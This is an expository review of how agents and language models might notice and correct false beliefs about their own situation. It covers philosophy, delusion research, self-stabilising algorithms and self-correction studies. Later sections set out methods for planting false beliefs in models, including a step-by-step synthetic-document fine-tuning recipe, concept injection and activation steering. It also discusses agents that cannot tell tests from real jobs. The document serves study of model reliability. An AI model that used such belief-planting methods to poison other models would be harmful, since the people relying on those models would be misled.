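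Another of Elga's examples bears directly on the simulation hypothesis. A person learns that someone tossed a coin while they slept. If it landed tails, their brain is now in a vat, receiving exactly the experiences they would have had anyway. Elga thinks they should be seriously uncertain about which situation they are in, and that it would be feeble to reply, "How lucky I am that it landed heads!" An agent would be in much the same position if half of its jobs were tests that its developers had made look exactly like real ones. It should put the chance that any given job is a test at 50%, and nothing it sees on the job should change that. An agent that is 99% sure either way can correct itself by thinking about its own position, but it can't find out which jobs are real that way.

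### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea because they can never put it in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Similarly, an agent can check its memory with its eyes, and later check its eyes by some other means, without ever testing everything at once.

An agent doesn't always have to judge a belief with the same faculties that produced it. If it wrongly remembers saving a file, it can look in the folder. It still has to trust its reading of the file list, but a faulty memory need not affect that. The check's reliability depends on whether the fault that caused the false belief also affects the check.

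Suppose each of two checks misses a certain error 20% of the time. If they fail independently, both miss it 4% of the time. If the same fault causes both to fail, both miss it 20% of the time, so the second check doesn't help catch the error.

False beliefs about one's own situation are especially likely to make checks fail together. An agent that believes its world is simulated, for example, can dismiss the result of every check as part of the simulation. It is then like Neurath's sailors, who must repair their ship at sea, if the planks they need to stand on are also rotten.

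### Delusions and dreams

Research on delusions offers some evidence on whether people form and check beliefs with separate faculties. In their 2011 review *Delusional Belief*, Max Coltheart, Robyn Langdon and Ryan McKay set out a two-factor theory in which one fault explains why a strange idea occurs to someone and another explains why they don't reject it.

Coltheart and colleagues' best-known example is Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. In 1997, Hadyn Ellis, Andrew Young and colleagues measured tiny changes in sweating as five people with the delusion looked at faces. Familiar faces produced no stronger response than unfamiliar ones. A man who recognises his wife's face but doesn't feel the usual response to it might well wonder whether she is his wife. However, some people with damage to the front of the brain also lack this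 response and don't think their relatives are impostors. Coltheart and colleagues infer that people with the delusion have a second fault, in how they evaluate beliefs, and tentatively link it to damage in the right frontal lobe.

If the theory is right, someone whose ability to evaluate beliefs is intact can reject a false idea that another part of the mind keeps producing. But people who already have a delusion would find it harder to correct, because their ability to evaluate beliefs is damaged too.

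Critics doubt that there are two separate faults. Brendan Maher argued in the 1970s that a delusion can be a normal attempt to explain a very strange experience. Philip Corlett, writing in 2019, disputed the evidence from people with frontal brain damage and favoured a single fault in how the brain handles surprising information. If perception and belief share such a mechanism, a fault in one is more likely to affect the other.

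Researchers also disagree about when the evaluation goes wrong. Coltheart, Peter Menzies and John Sutton argued in 2010 that the impostor idea is a reasonable inference at first, because it explains the missing feeling so well, and that the mistake is ignoring later evidence. McKay objected that the idea is too improbable to accept even at the start. If the odds of an impostor are initially one to a million, and the missing feeling is a thousand times more likely with an impostor than without one, the odds rise only to one to a thousand.

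Some people seem to reason their way out of delusions. The mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia, wrote in his Nobel Prize autobiography that he gradually began to "intellectually reject" some of his delusional thinking, starting with its political side. But his illness may have been easing anyway, which could have improved his reasoning, so it is hard to know how much the reasoning itself helped.

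Contradiction alone can fail to correct a false belief. In 1959, the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three patients at a hospital in Ypsilanti, Michigan, who each believed that he was Christ. They met regularly for two years, and none of them recovered. One decided that the other two must be insane because they were patients in a mental hospital, but he didn't apply this reasoning to himself.

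Dreams provide a more common example of recovery. Most dreamers believe they are awake, but in a lucid dream the sleeper realises that they are dreaming. Stephen LaBerge and colleagues confirmed in 1981 that this happens during sleep. Their sleepers signalled from within dreams with eye movements agreed on beforehand, while recordings showed that they were in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams.

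People who want lucid dreams often practise reality tests. One test is to read some text, look away and reread it, because text in dreams tends to change. The sleeping mind seems to be poor at keeping text the same but still able to notice the change, so the test doesn't depend entirely on the faculty that is failing. The dreamer also has to remember to do the test, so people practise it while awake, hoping the habit will carry over into dreams. In a 2017 Australian study led by Denholm Aspy, one group combined reality tests with waking after about five hours and rehearsing an intention to notice that they were dreaming. They had lucid dreams on about 17% of nights in the following week, so even with preparation they usually failed to notice that they were dreaming.

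### Recovery without finding the fault

A system can also correct itself without detecting the fault. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1974) calls a system self-stabilising if it always reaches a legitimate state from any starting state in a finite number of steps. His example is a ring of machines that have to take turns, as computers might when they share a printer. Each machine can see only its own state and those of its neighbours. In a legitimate state, exactly one machine is allowed to move.

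Take a ring of three machines, A, B and C, each of which stores a number from 0 to 3. They follow these rules:

- If A's number is the same as C's, A may move. It adds 1 to its number, going from 3 back to 0.
- If B's number differs from A's, B may move. It copies A's number.
- If C's number differs from B's, C may move. It copies B's number.

Now suppose a fault leaves the machines with the numbers 2, 0 and 2, so that all three are allowed to move. If several could move, something outside the machines' control picks one at a time. One possible sequence is:

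| Event | A | B | C | Machines that may move next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted start | 2 | 0 | 2 | A, B and C |
| A adds 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | B and C |
| C copies B | 3 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B copies A | 3 | 3 | 0 | C |
| C copies B | 3 | 3 | 3 | A |
| A adds 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | B |

The three machines can hold 64 combinations of numbers. Exactly one machine may move in 28 of these, two in 24, and all three in 12. The 36 combinations in which more than one machine may move are faulty. From any of them, the ring recovers in at most two moves, whichever machine goes first. After that, only one machine may move at a time, and the turn passes round the ring.

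Larger rings also recover if there are enough possible numbers. At least one machine can always move, because if every machine except A matches its left-hand neighbour, all the numbers are equal and A can move. A keeps adding 1 until it reaches a number that no other machine holds. It can't move again until the others have copied this number all the way round, and by then all the machines hold the same number. In his 1974 paper, Dijkstra gives the condition K > N for a ring of N + 1 machines with K possible numbers each. Here N is 2 and K is 4.

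One machine has to follow a different rule from the others. *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1973) shows that if all the machines are identical and their number is not prime, a symmetrical fault can last forever. For example, in a ring of four, each machine could start with the same number as the one opposite it, and the two could keep making the same moves.

Each machine in the ring follows its ordinary rule, and the corrupted numbers disappear as a result, without any machine detecting an error. So a system may still recover even if its faulty check can't find its own fault.

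An agent could use the same idea by repeatedly replacing what it remembers with what it observes. If it reads a working clock before each step, a false date will last only until the next reading, but it can last indefinitely if the agent reads the clock once and then relies on memory. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Self-Stabilization* proves more generally that, unless only one answer could ever be correct, a self-stabilising algorithm can never stop, because a fault could leave it in a finished state with the wrong answer.

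However, the ring only has to make its numbers fit together, not match anything in the outside world. An agent trying to get the date right needs a working clock as well as a good rule. If the clock is always wrong, the agent will keep restoring the error.

A self-stabilising system can recover from any state, but only if its program is intact. As the Max Planck Institute for Informatics explains, a designer cannot ensure recovery if faults can also corrupt the program. Suppose a fault changes A's rule so that A copies C whenever their numbers differ. As soon as all three machines hold the same number, none of them can move again. Elga set much the same condition in his footnote, where the pilot's calculation could be faulty but her response to the news of hypoxia had to be sound.

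A language model's context is roughly its state and its weights are roughly its program, though the model also takes instructions from its context. A good routine could overwrite a false entry in an agent's notes, whereas a tendency to treat every unexpected date as fake is a fault in the program. But a note such as "all search results here are simulated", though part of the state, can disable the routine that would have corrected the note.

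### Recovering without knowing it

A self-stabilising algorithm is certain to recover, but according to Beauquier, Pilard and Rozoy (2005), it cannot detect by itself that it has done so. Blin, Johnen and colleagues explain why in *Silent Anonymous Snap-Stabilizing Termination Detection*. Suppose each machine stores a note recording whether the system has recovered. A fault could corrupt the system and set every note to "recovered", and a machine reading its note could not tell that it was false.

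An outside observer can sometimes do better. Beauquier and colleagues show that, in certain networks, a single observing process can detect when the system has stabilised without interfering with it. But the observer must work correctly, and Blin and colleagues point out that some earlier designs assumed that faults could not affect the observer.

Blin and colleagues describe a way round this. Each time a machine queries whether it has recovered, the system runs a new check across the whole network. The first answer after the faults stop is correct, even if the rest of the system was still recovering when the query began. The machine has to wait for the new check to finish rather than use a stored answer. The method also requires an intact program and an upper limit on how far apart any two machines in the network are.

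An agent's claim to have corrected a mistake is therefore weak evidence if the agent would have made the same claim without correcting it. LaBerge's experiments were better designed because the sleepers and the researchers agreed on the signal in advance, and the recordings showed independently that the sleepers were dreaming when they gave it.

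## Self-consistency checks and reflection in language models

Since 2022, developers have tried to make language models check themselves by having them answer the same question many times, criticise their own work and write lessons for their next attempt, and by training them to look for their own mistakes. Most tests of these methods used maths problems, puzzles or code, so they give only indirect evidence about whether an agent can correct false beliefs about its own situation.

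### Asking the same question many times

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer one question in several ways. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, made use of this with a simple procedure:

1. Give the model a question, along with examples that show it how to reason in writing before it answers.
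2. Run it many times on the same prompt (they used 40 runs).
3. Ignore the reasoning and choose the final answer that came up most often.

Self-consistency, which samples several lines of reasoning from a model and takes the most common answer, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school maths problems. The method assumes that sound lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones go wrong in different ways.

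Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the runs are independent, a model that is right 60% of the time in a single run will be right about 73% of the time by majority vote over nine runs. A model that is right only 20% of the time will be right about 2% of the time. Voting makes the model's usual answer even more likely to be chosen, so agreement between runs is evidence that the answer is stable but doesn't show that it is true.

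Self-consistency checks are poorly suited to correcting an agent's false beliefs about its own situation, because all the runs share the same weights and context. If the agent's record contains a false confirmation that a file was saved, that confirmation is in every run's context.

Disagreement between runs can be more informative than agreement. If the record shows a save command but no reply, some runs may conclude that the agent saved the file and others that it didn't. This split suggests that the record doesn't settle the question and that the agent should look in the folder. Taking a vote would discard this warning. Developers could also vary what the runs read, for instance by hiding a receipt for the save from half of them. If only the runs that saw the receipt believed the file was saved, the agent would know that its belief rested on the receipt and could check it.

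### Critique and revision

A model can also review its own work. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a draft, lists specific problems and ways to fix them, and rewrites the draft with this feedback in its context. It repeats the review and rewriting until it finds nothing more to change, for at most four rounds.

Revision helped a great deal with style and with long lists of requirements. With GPT-4, the preference score for conversational replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the score for writing a sentence that included up to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%. GPT-4's accuracy in maths barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if every answer it criticised had been wrong, it would have missed roughly three quarters of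 its errors. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, the gains in maths exceeded five percentage points.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some earlier successes at self-correction depended on the answer key. The experimenters had stopped the process as soon as the model reached the right answer, so it had no chance to change it to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. When it had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of review. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two such rounds.

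Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models being unable to judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, the wrong options often looked relevant, and being asked to review its answer may have pushed GPT-3.5 towards one of them. Having several copies of a model debate one another did not solve the problem. On school maths, debate with nine responses was 83.0% accurate, while a simple vote over nine independent responses was 88.2% accurate.

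Rereading its record can help an agent correct a false belief about its situation if the record contains evidence against that belief. For example, an agent that noted a file as saved might find an error message it had overlooked. If the record contains only a false confirmation that the file was saved, rereading won't reveal the mistake. A general request to reconsider could also make the agent give up true beliefs.

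Huang and colleagues also ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one in the first place. One possible reason is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Another is that the agent may have learned something since it first answered.

### Lessons carried to the next attempt

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempts a task and an evaluator judges whether the attempt has gone wrong. If it has, a language model reads the transcript and writes a short lesson. The software then resets the environment and starts a new attempt with the lesson in the agent's context. The agent keeps only its most recent lessons, usually no more than three. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses the same design and limit.

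The evaluator can be simple. In a simulated household, one version triggered a lesson when the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. With these lessons, agents completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated attempts. Agents that restarted without lessons stopped improving after the sixth or seventh attempt.

The agent often failed because it falsely believed it was holding an object it had never picked up. Shinn and colleagues report that the lessons eliminated almost all of these cases. Software that counts repeated actions can catch such a belief even if the agent doesn't notice the error, because actions based on the belief keep failing. It would not catch an agent's false belief that its world is simulated if the agent's actions have the effects it expects.

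One example shows that a lesson can work even when part of it is wrong. An agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp on it, and then walked to desk 2, which had none. It decided that it had found the lamp and tried twice to use it, but each time the response was "Nothing happens". Its lesson was that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded. It picked up the mug first again, so the advice about the order was probably irrelevant, and the useful part was the lamp's location.

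Each restart is an outside reset, which removes the false belief whether or not the lesson is right. But both groups of agents had restarts, so the lessons account for the difference between them. The agent's own contribution is to avoid repeating the mistake. Outside a simulation, an agent often can't return to the starting state, for instance if it has already emailed a customer.

To benefit from written lessons, a model also needs a reliable signal of failure. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without any reflection. When it reflected without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell which programs were already correct and broke some of them. With tests but no written lessons it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%.

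In the Reflexion experiments, GPT-4 wrote the tests for its own programs, so the tests could share its misunderstandings. On one set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. On another set, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80.1% to 91.0%. In a simulated online shop, where success depended on thinking of very different searches, the agent wrote unhelpful lessons and showed no improvement after four attempts.

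### Errors that a model corrects only in others' work

A model may fail to correct an error even though it knows enough to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by presenting the same planted error in two ways. In one, the error is in the user's message. In the other, it is in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. The blind spot is

1 − P(right answer | error in its own reply) / P(right answer | same error in the user's message).

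A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when it is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%, on errors ranging from "1 + 1 = 3" to real mistakes in long solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models on which the test could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

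Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after an error in its own reply only 4.5% of the time, compared with 79.3% when "Wait" was added. The model could already correct most of these errors, but rarely did without the added word.

Tsui traces this largely to training data. In typical collections of example conversations, the median response contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the medians in two collections of reasoning-model output are 30 and 170. People who write example answers tend to leave out their mistakes, so a model trained on those answers has few examples of correction to learn from.

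In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of activations that distinguishes the model's own words from the user's. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for the user's words made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" barely affected this pattern, so it seems to work differently. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that methods for improving self-correction do not explain why writing an error makes a model less able to detect it.

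The size of the blind spot depends on the planted errors. Models caught only 4.3–10.8% of their own uncorrected mistakes when shown the same mistakes in a user's message, so they knew enough to correct at least that share. The effect is also not universal. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a range of open models, including some not trained for long reasoning, often corrected errors inserted into their own chain of thought.

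An agent's developers could work around the blind spot by presenting the agent's conclusions to it as someone else's. A model that has written "I saved the file" might question the statement more readily if it came from a user. But this only makes the model more likely to look for a mistake. If the sole evidence is a false confirmation that the file was saved, the model would be misled no matter who it thought had made the statement.

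### Training a model to correct itself

If a lack of examples causes the blind spot, more examples should reduce it. Tsui tested this on Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Take a collection of written reasoning by models that often notice and correct their own mistakes.
2. Sample 10% of it and keep the shorter pieces, which leaves 5,306 examples.
3. Train the model to imitate them, going through the whole set twice.
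4. Repeat the blind-spot test.

The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average, and from 97% to 35% on school maths. Over 98% of the examples were not about maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when not to change an answer. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a trained model's second attempts at maths problems were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before the training, and changed right answers to wrong ones 1.4% of the time, down from 15.8%.

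After training like this, an agent can correct its own mistakes without anyone pointing out each one. But its context must still contain something that conflicts with the false belief, and the agent must have learned to treat that kind of conflict as a reason for doubt. A habit of rechecking sums might carry over to dates and receipts, as the habit in Tsui's experiment carried over to maths, but neither study tested this. Training can also teach the wrong reaction, as it did with Gemini's date confusion.

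### What reasoning models changed

By 2025, many leading models had learned to reason at length before answering, often through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They frequently wrote things like "Wait, let me check that". Tsui found that their blind spots were small, and that some were even negative, meaning that the model corrected its own errors more often than a user's.

But most of this checking doesn't change the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. In over 90% of cases, further reflection left the answer as it was or confirmed that it was right. It usually corrected a wrong answer less than 2% of the time. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

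These figures understate how much the models correct themselves, because they leave out mistakes a model fixed before its first answer. Many first answers were also already correct. Still, the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so the amount of checking poorly matched the need for it. Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on examples of reasoning with different amounts of reflection. More reflection in the examples raised accuracy by about four percentage points, almost entirely by improving first answers.

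A sudden change of approach is not a reliable sign of insight either. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) analysed over a million pieces of reasoning, mostly by small models, and found such changes in about 6%. On maths problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right 14.4% of the time when it changed approach and 32.7% of the time when it didn't. Models may change approach more often when they are struggling, but a smaller gap remained among attempts at the same problem.

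Telling the same model to reconsider worked better. Its accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. On cryptic crosswords, the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Reconsidering helped most when the model had been unsure of its first answer. A developer might therefore save effort by asking for a second look only when a model is uncertain, but this would miss an agent that is confidently wrong about its situation.

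Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct update to Huang and colleagues' result in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They asked five newer models to review their answers without outside feedback, and accuracy now rose on most tasks. The largest gains were on logic puzzles in which the model must find true and false values that satisfy a formula. These puzzles can be very hard to solve, but anyone can check a proposed solution against the formula. Review removed about 66% of the errors on these puzzles, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

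On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, review turned right answers into wrong ones up to 13.25% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after review, with no right answers changed to wrong ones. On one set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, however, it corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. In a word game with no clearly correct move, it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and did slightly worse.

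Unaided review seems to work best when the model has everything it needs to check its answer. For example, an agent with a complete record could check whether it has already sent a message, but it usually can't tell from the record alone whether a receipt is genuine or whether the recipient exists.

It is unclear whether more capable models will correct a larger share of their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones, because the errors stronger models make are more fundamental. But a study of agents performing tasks found that, within one family of models, the stronger ones corrected a larger share of their errors.

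### How often agents correct their own errors at work

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 recordings of agents using computers and websites, and identified 1,403 errors that arose naturally. The errors included misread instructions, unsupported assumptions and repeated actions that made no progress. Two language models labelled the errors separately, and three researchers checked every label. In the resulting dataset, ReInBench, an error counts as corrected if the agent resolved it through its own reasoning and actions, without additional outside help.

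| Tasks | Model | Runs | Errors | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% |
| Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% |
| Desktop | Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% |
| Desktop | All three | 986 | 1,202 | 659 | 54.8% |
| Web | GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% |

The agents corrected 725 errors, just over half of the total. The gap between desktop and web tasks is hard to interpret because the two groups used different models and software. The web recordings also lacked screenshots, so the researchers had less evidence that an agent had corrected an error. The improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more reliable, since it also appears among only the tasks on which all three desktop models made errors (from 43.8% to 64.4%).

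Corrections were usually quick. Half of those the researchers could time took no more than two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. In one case, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later and, three steps after that, reopened the airline's site to start again. Agents that noticed an error generally did so within about a step, but the time they took to fix it varied more.

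In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent never visibly recognised the error. Duan and colleagues describe how an agent could keep switching between two product pages, although it already knows which product meets the requirements, and eventually pick the right one. Its ordinary work resolves the error, much as Dijkstra's ring of machines recovers without detecting a fault. If the error was a false belief, this might be drift.

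After correcting one error, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. They may have learned from the first correction. Some types of error may also be easier to correct, in which case an agent would tend to succeed both times.

Agents did no better when they corrected only some of their errors than when they corrected none. In the 727 runs with at least one error, they completed the task 60.0% of the time when they corrected every error, 18.0% when they corrected only some, and 20.6% when they corrected none. A single uncorrected error can be enough to ruin a task. However, a partly corrected run must contain at least two errors, so that group may include harder tasks. The figures don't show how many of the failed tasks would have succeeded if someone had corrected the remaining errors.

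Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, from up to five steps of an agent's work, whether it would correct an error on the desktop tasks. The system identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent never corrected, depending on the model. This could help a supervisor decide when to step in, although the researchers did not test interventions.

The results are encouraging for some false beliefs about an agent's situation. The agent that typed in the address bar was wrong about what it had just done and discovered the mistake itself. But most of the errors were local slips, and the study doesn't report separate figures for false beliefs about the agent's own situation. All four models also came out by early 2026, so they are no longer the most capable.

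The environment also gave agents feedback after each action. When an agent typed in the wrong place, the next screenshot could show the misplaced text. An agent that wrongly believes it is working in a simulation may get no such feedback.

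## Experiments that plant a false belief and watch whether the model notices

Researchers who plant an error in an agent know the truth, what caused the error and when it began, and they can run the same model without it for comparison. When an agent makes a mistake by itself, they have to work out afterwards what it believed and when it went wrong. But a planted error may not behave like a natural one.

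Experimenters have planted errors in models' weights, activations and written reasoning. Most were ordinary falsehoods, such as a wrong baking temperature. A few concerned the model's own situation, such as whether it had chosen a word itself.

### False facts in the weights

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make a model believe 24 false facts, usually one at a time. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, imitates the way a model picks up facts from its original training text:

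1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the false fact is true.
2. Have a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook pages and academic papers.
3. Add 40,000 ordinary web pages, so that the trained model doesn't bring up the fact at every opportunity.
4. Train the model to predict all of this text.

Some of the facts were plausible news, for example that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also stated the facts in a system prompt and tried a technique that edits particular associations in the model's weights.

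The trained models generally acted on the planted facts. A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F could use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, their belief in the planted facts fell only slightly. In another test, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The trained models mostly kept their beliefs and often tried to persuade the second model, whereas models given the fact only in a system prompt often gave it up.

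Longer reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B think for up to 1,200 tokens and encouraged it to question whether its knowledge was reliable. It switched between the false belief and the true one in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it recalled that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth if the planted claim was absurd and away from it if the claim was plausible.

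Models were most likely to reject the absurd facts. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. On most measures, the probability the original model assigned to a false fact accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the planting worked. The logic of belief revision would suggest this, because a false law of gravity conflicts with far more of what a model has learned, including facts about planets, than a false report about Indonesia does.

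Even when each training document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, belief fell only for the absurd facts. The models could recognise such documents as false when asked, but they learned the contents anyway.

Slocum and colleagues also asked models which false information they had recently learned. Some named the planted fact. But they named it about as often when asked which *true* information they had recently learned, so the fact probably just stood out to them. A model may therefore single out a planted belief without doubting it.

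Beliefs planted through the context hold up less well than beliefs trained directly into the weights. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to strengthen context-planted beliefs by training a model on documents that each follow a block of text stating the relevant false fact. According to the paper, this works better than an ordinary prompt, but the beliefs give way when someone argues with the model over several turns.

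None of these facts was about the model's present situation. The closest were events from after the model's training text ended, because the weights contain nothing that contradicts them, just as nothing there contradicts a false belief about today's date or about whether the current job is a test. These events were also the hardest planted facts to tell apart from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate planted falsehoods from true statements, and the probes failed on every one of these events. A model with a false situational belief in its weights is therefore unlikely to discover the error by thinking harder, and would probably need outside evidence.

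### Injected concepts

Experimenters can also change a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or its text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this method to test whether models notice the interference. To find a pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of its activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A model that says no is wrong about its own situation.

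Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the most effective strength and point in the network. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought before writing the concept's name, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own output, and then name the concept. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In a typical failure, when the injected concept was "ocean", a model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

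The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of its 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection. An agent in ordinary use would not be asked even that question.

Another of Lindsey's tests planted a false belief about a past action. The model was asked to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the concept after the answer did not have this effect.

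So the model seems to compare what it said with traces of what it was about to say. This is a sensible way to detect words that someone else inserted, but if the same interference also corrupted the traces, the check confirms the false belief.

### What the models detect

Experiments on open models have since reproduced the basic result. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials and Llama in up to 31.7%, depending on where in the network the concept was injected. Neither gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. But the models named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever concept had been injected.

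Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual without knowing what it is. Some of the detections may not be genuine, because injection also made Qwen more willing to agree with strange claims. At one of the settings where it detected injections well, it answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, but it reported thoughts injected into itself more often than that.

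Models may not be detecting a change in their activations. If a test offers only two options, a model that notices only that something is odd can give the same answers as one that detects the change. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two by adding trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when given a third option for manipulation through the prompt, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that these tests can't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

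A general sense that something is odd would still help the model recover. Like the pilot who learns she may be short of oxygen, the model would have a reason to check its conclusions.

Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whether an injection had occurred. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, barely above the 0.2% without an injection. After the model read a document explaining how it could detect such changes, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one. Even without the document, signs of detection appeared partway through the network and faded before the output. However, the same document made Llama-3.3-70B much less accurate, so explaining the mechanism does not help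 every model.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) attributes some of this underreporting to training. In Gemma 3 27B, some internal features make the model answer "no" by default, and it says "yes" only when signs of an injection suppress them. Disabling the activation pattern behind the model's refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Yet the model's later training also makes detection possible. Before that training, it said "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection.

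### Correcting an answer under interference

Detecting interference is of little use if the model can't correct for it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them, which means pushing their activations towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. While the steering continued, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, though it included a law from optics.

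Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted its answer in 7.4% of trials, and the new attempt was better in about half of these, or 3.8% of the total. Four smaller models did this in under 1% of trials. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restarts to 31.7% of trials and its recoveries to 14.8%. Each attempt was about as likely to succeed as before.

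To find out what triggered the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of the off-topic answers to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. The model can therefore notice the problem by reading what it has written, without sensing the steering itself. Steering makes it less likely to notice the problem and less able to recover.

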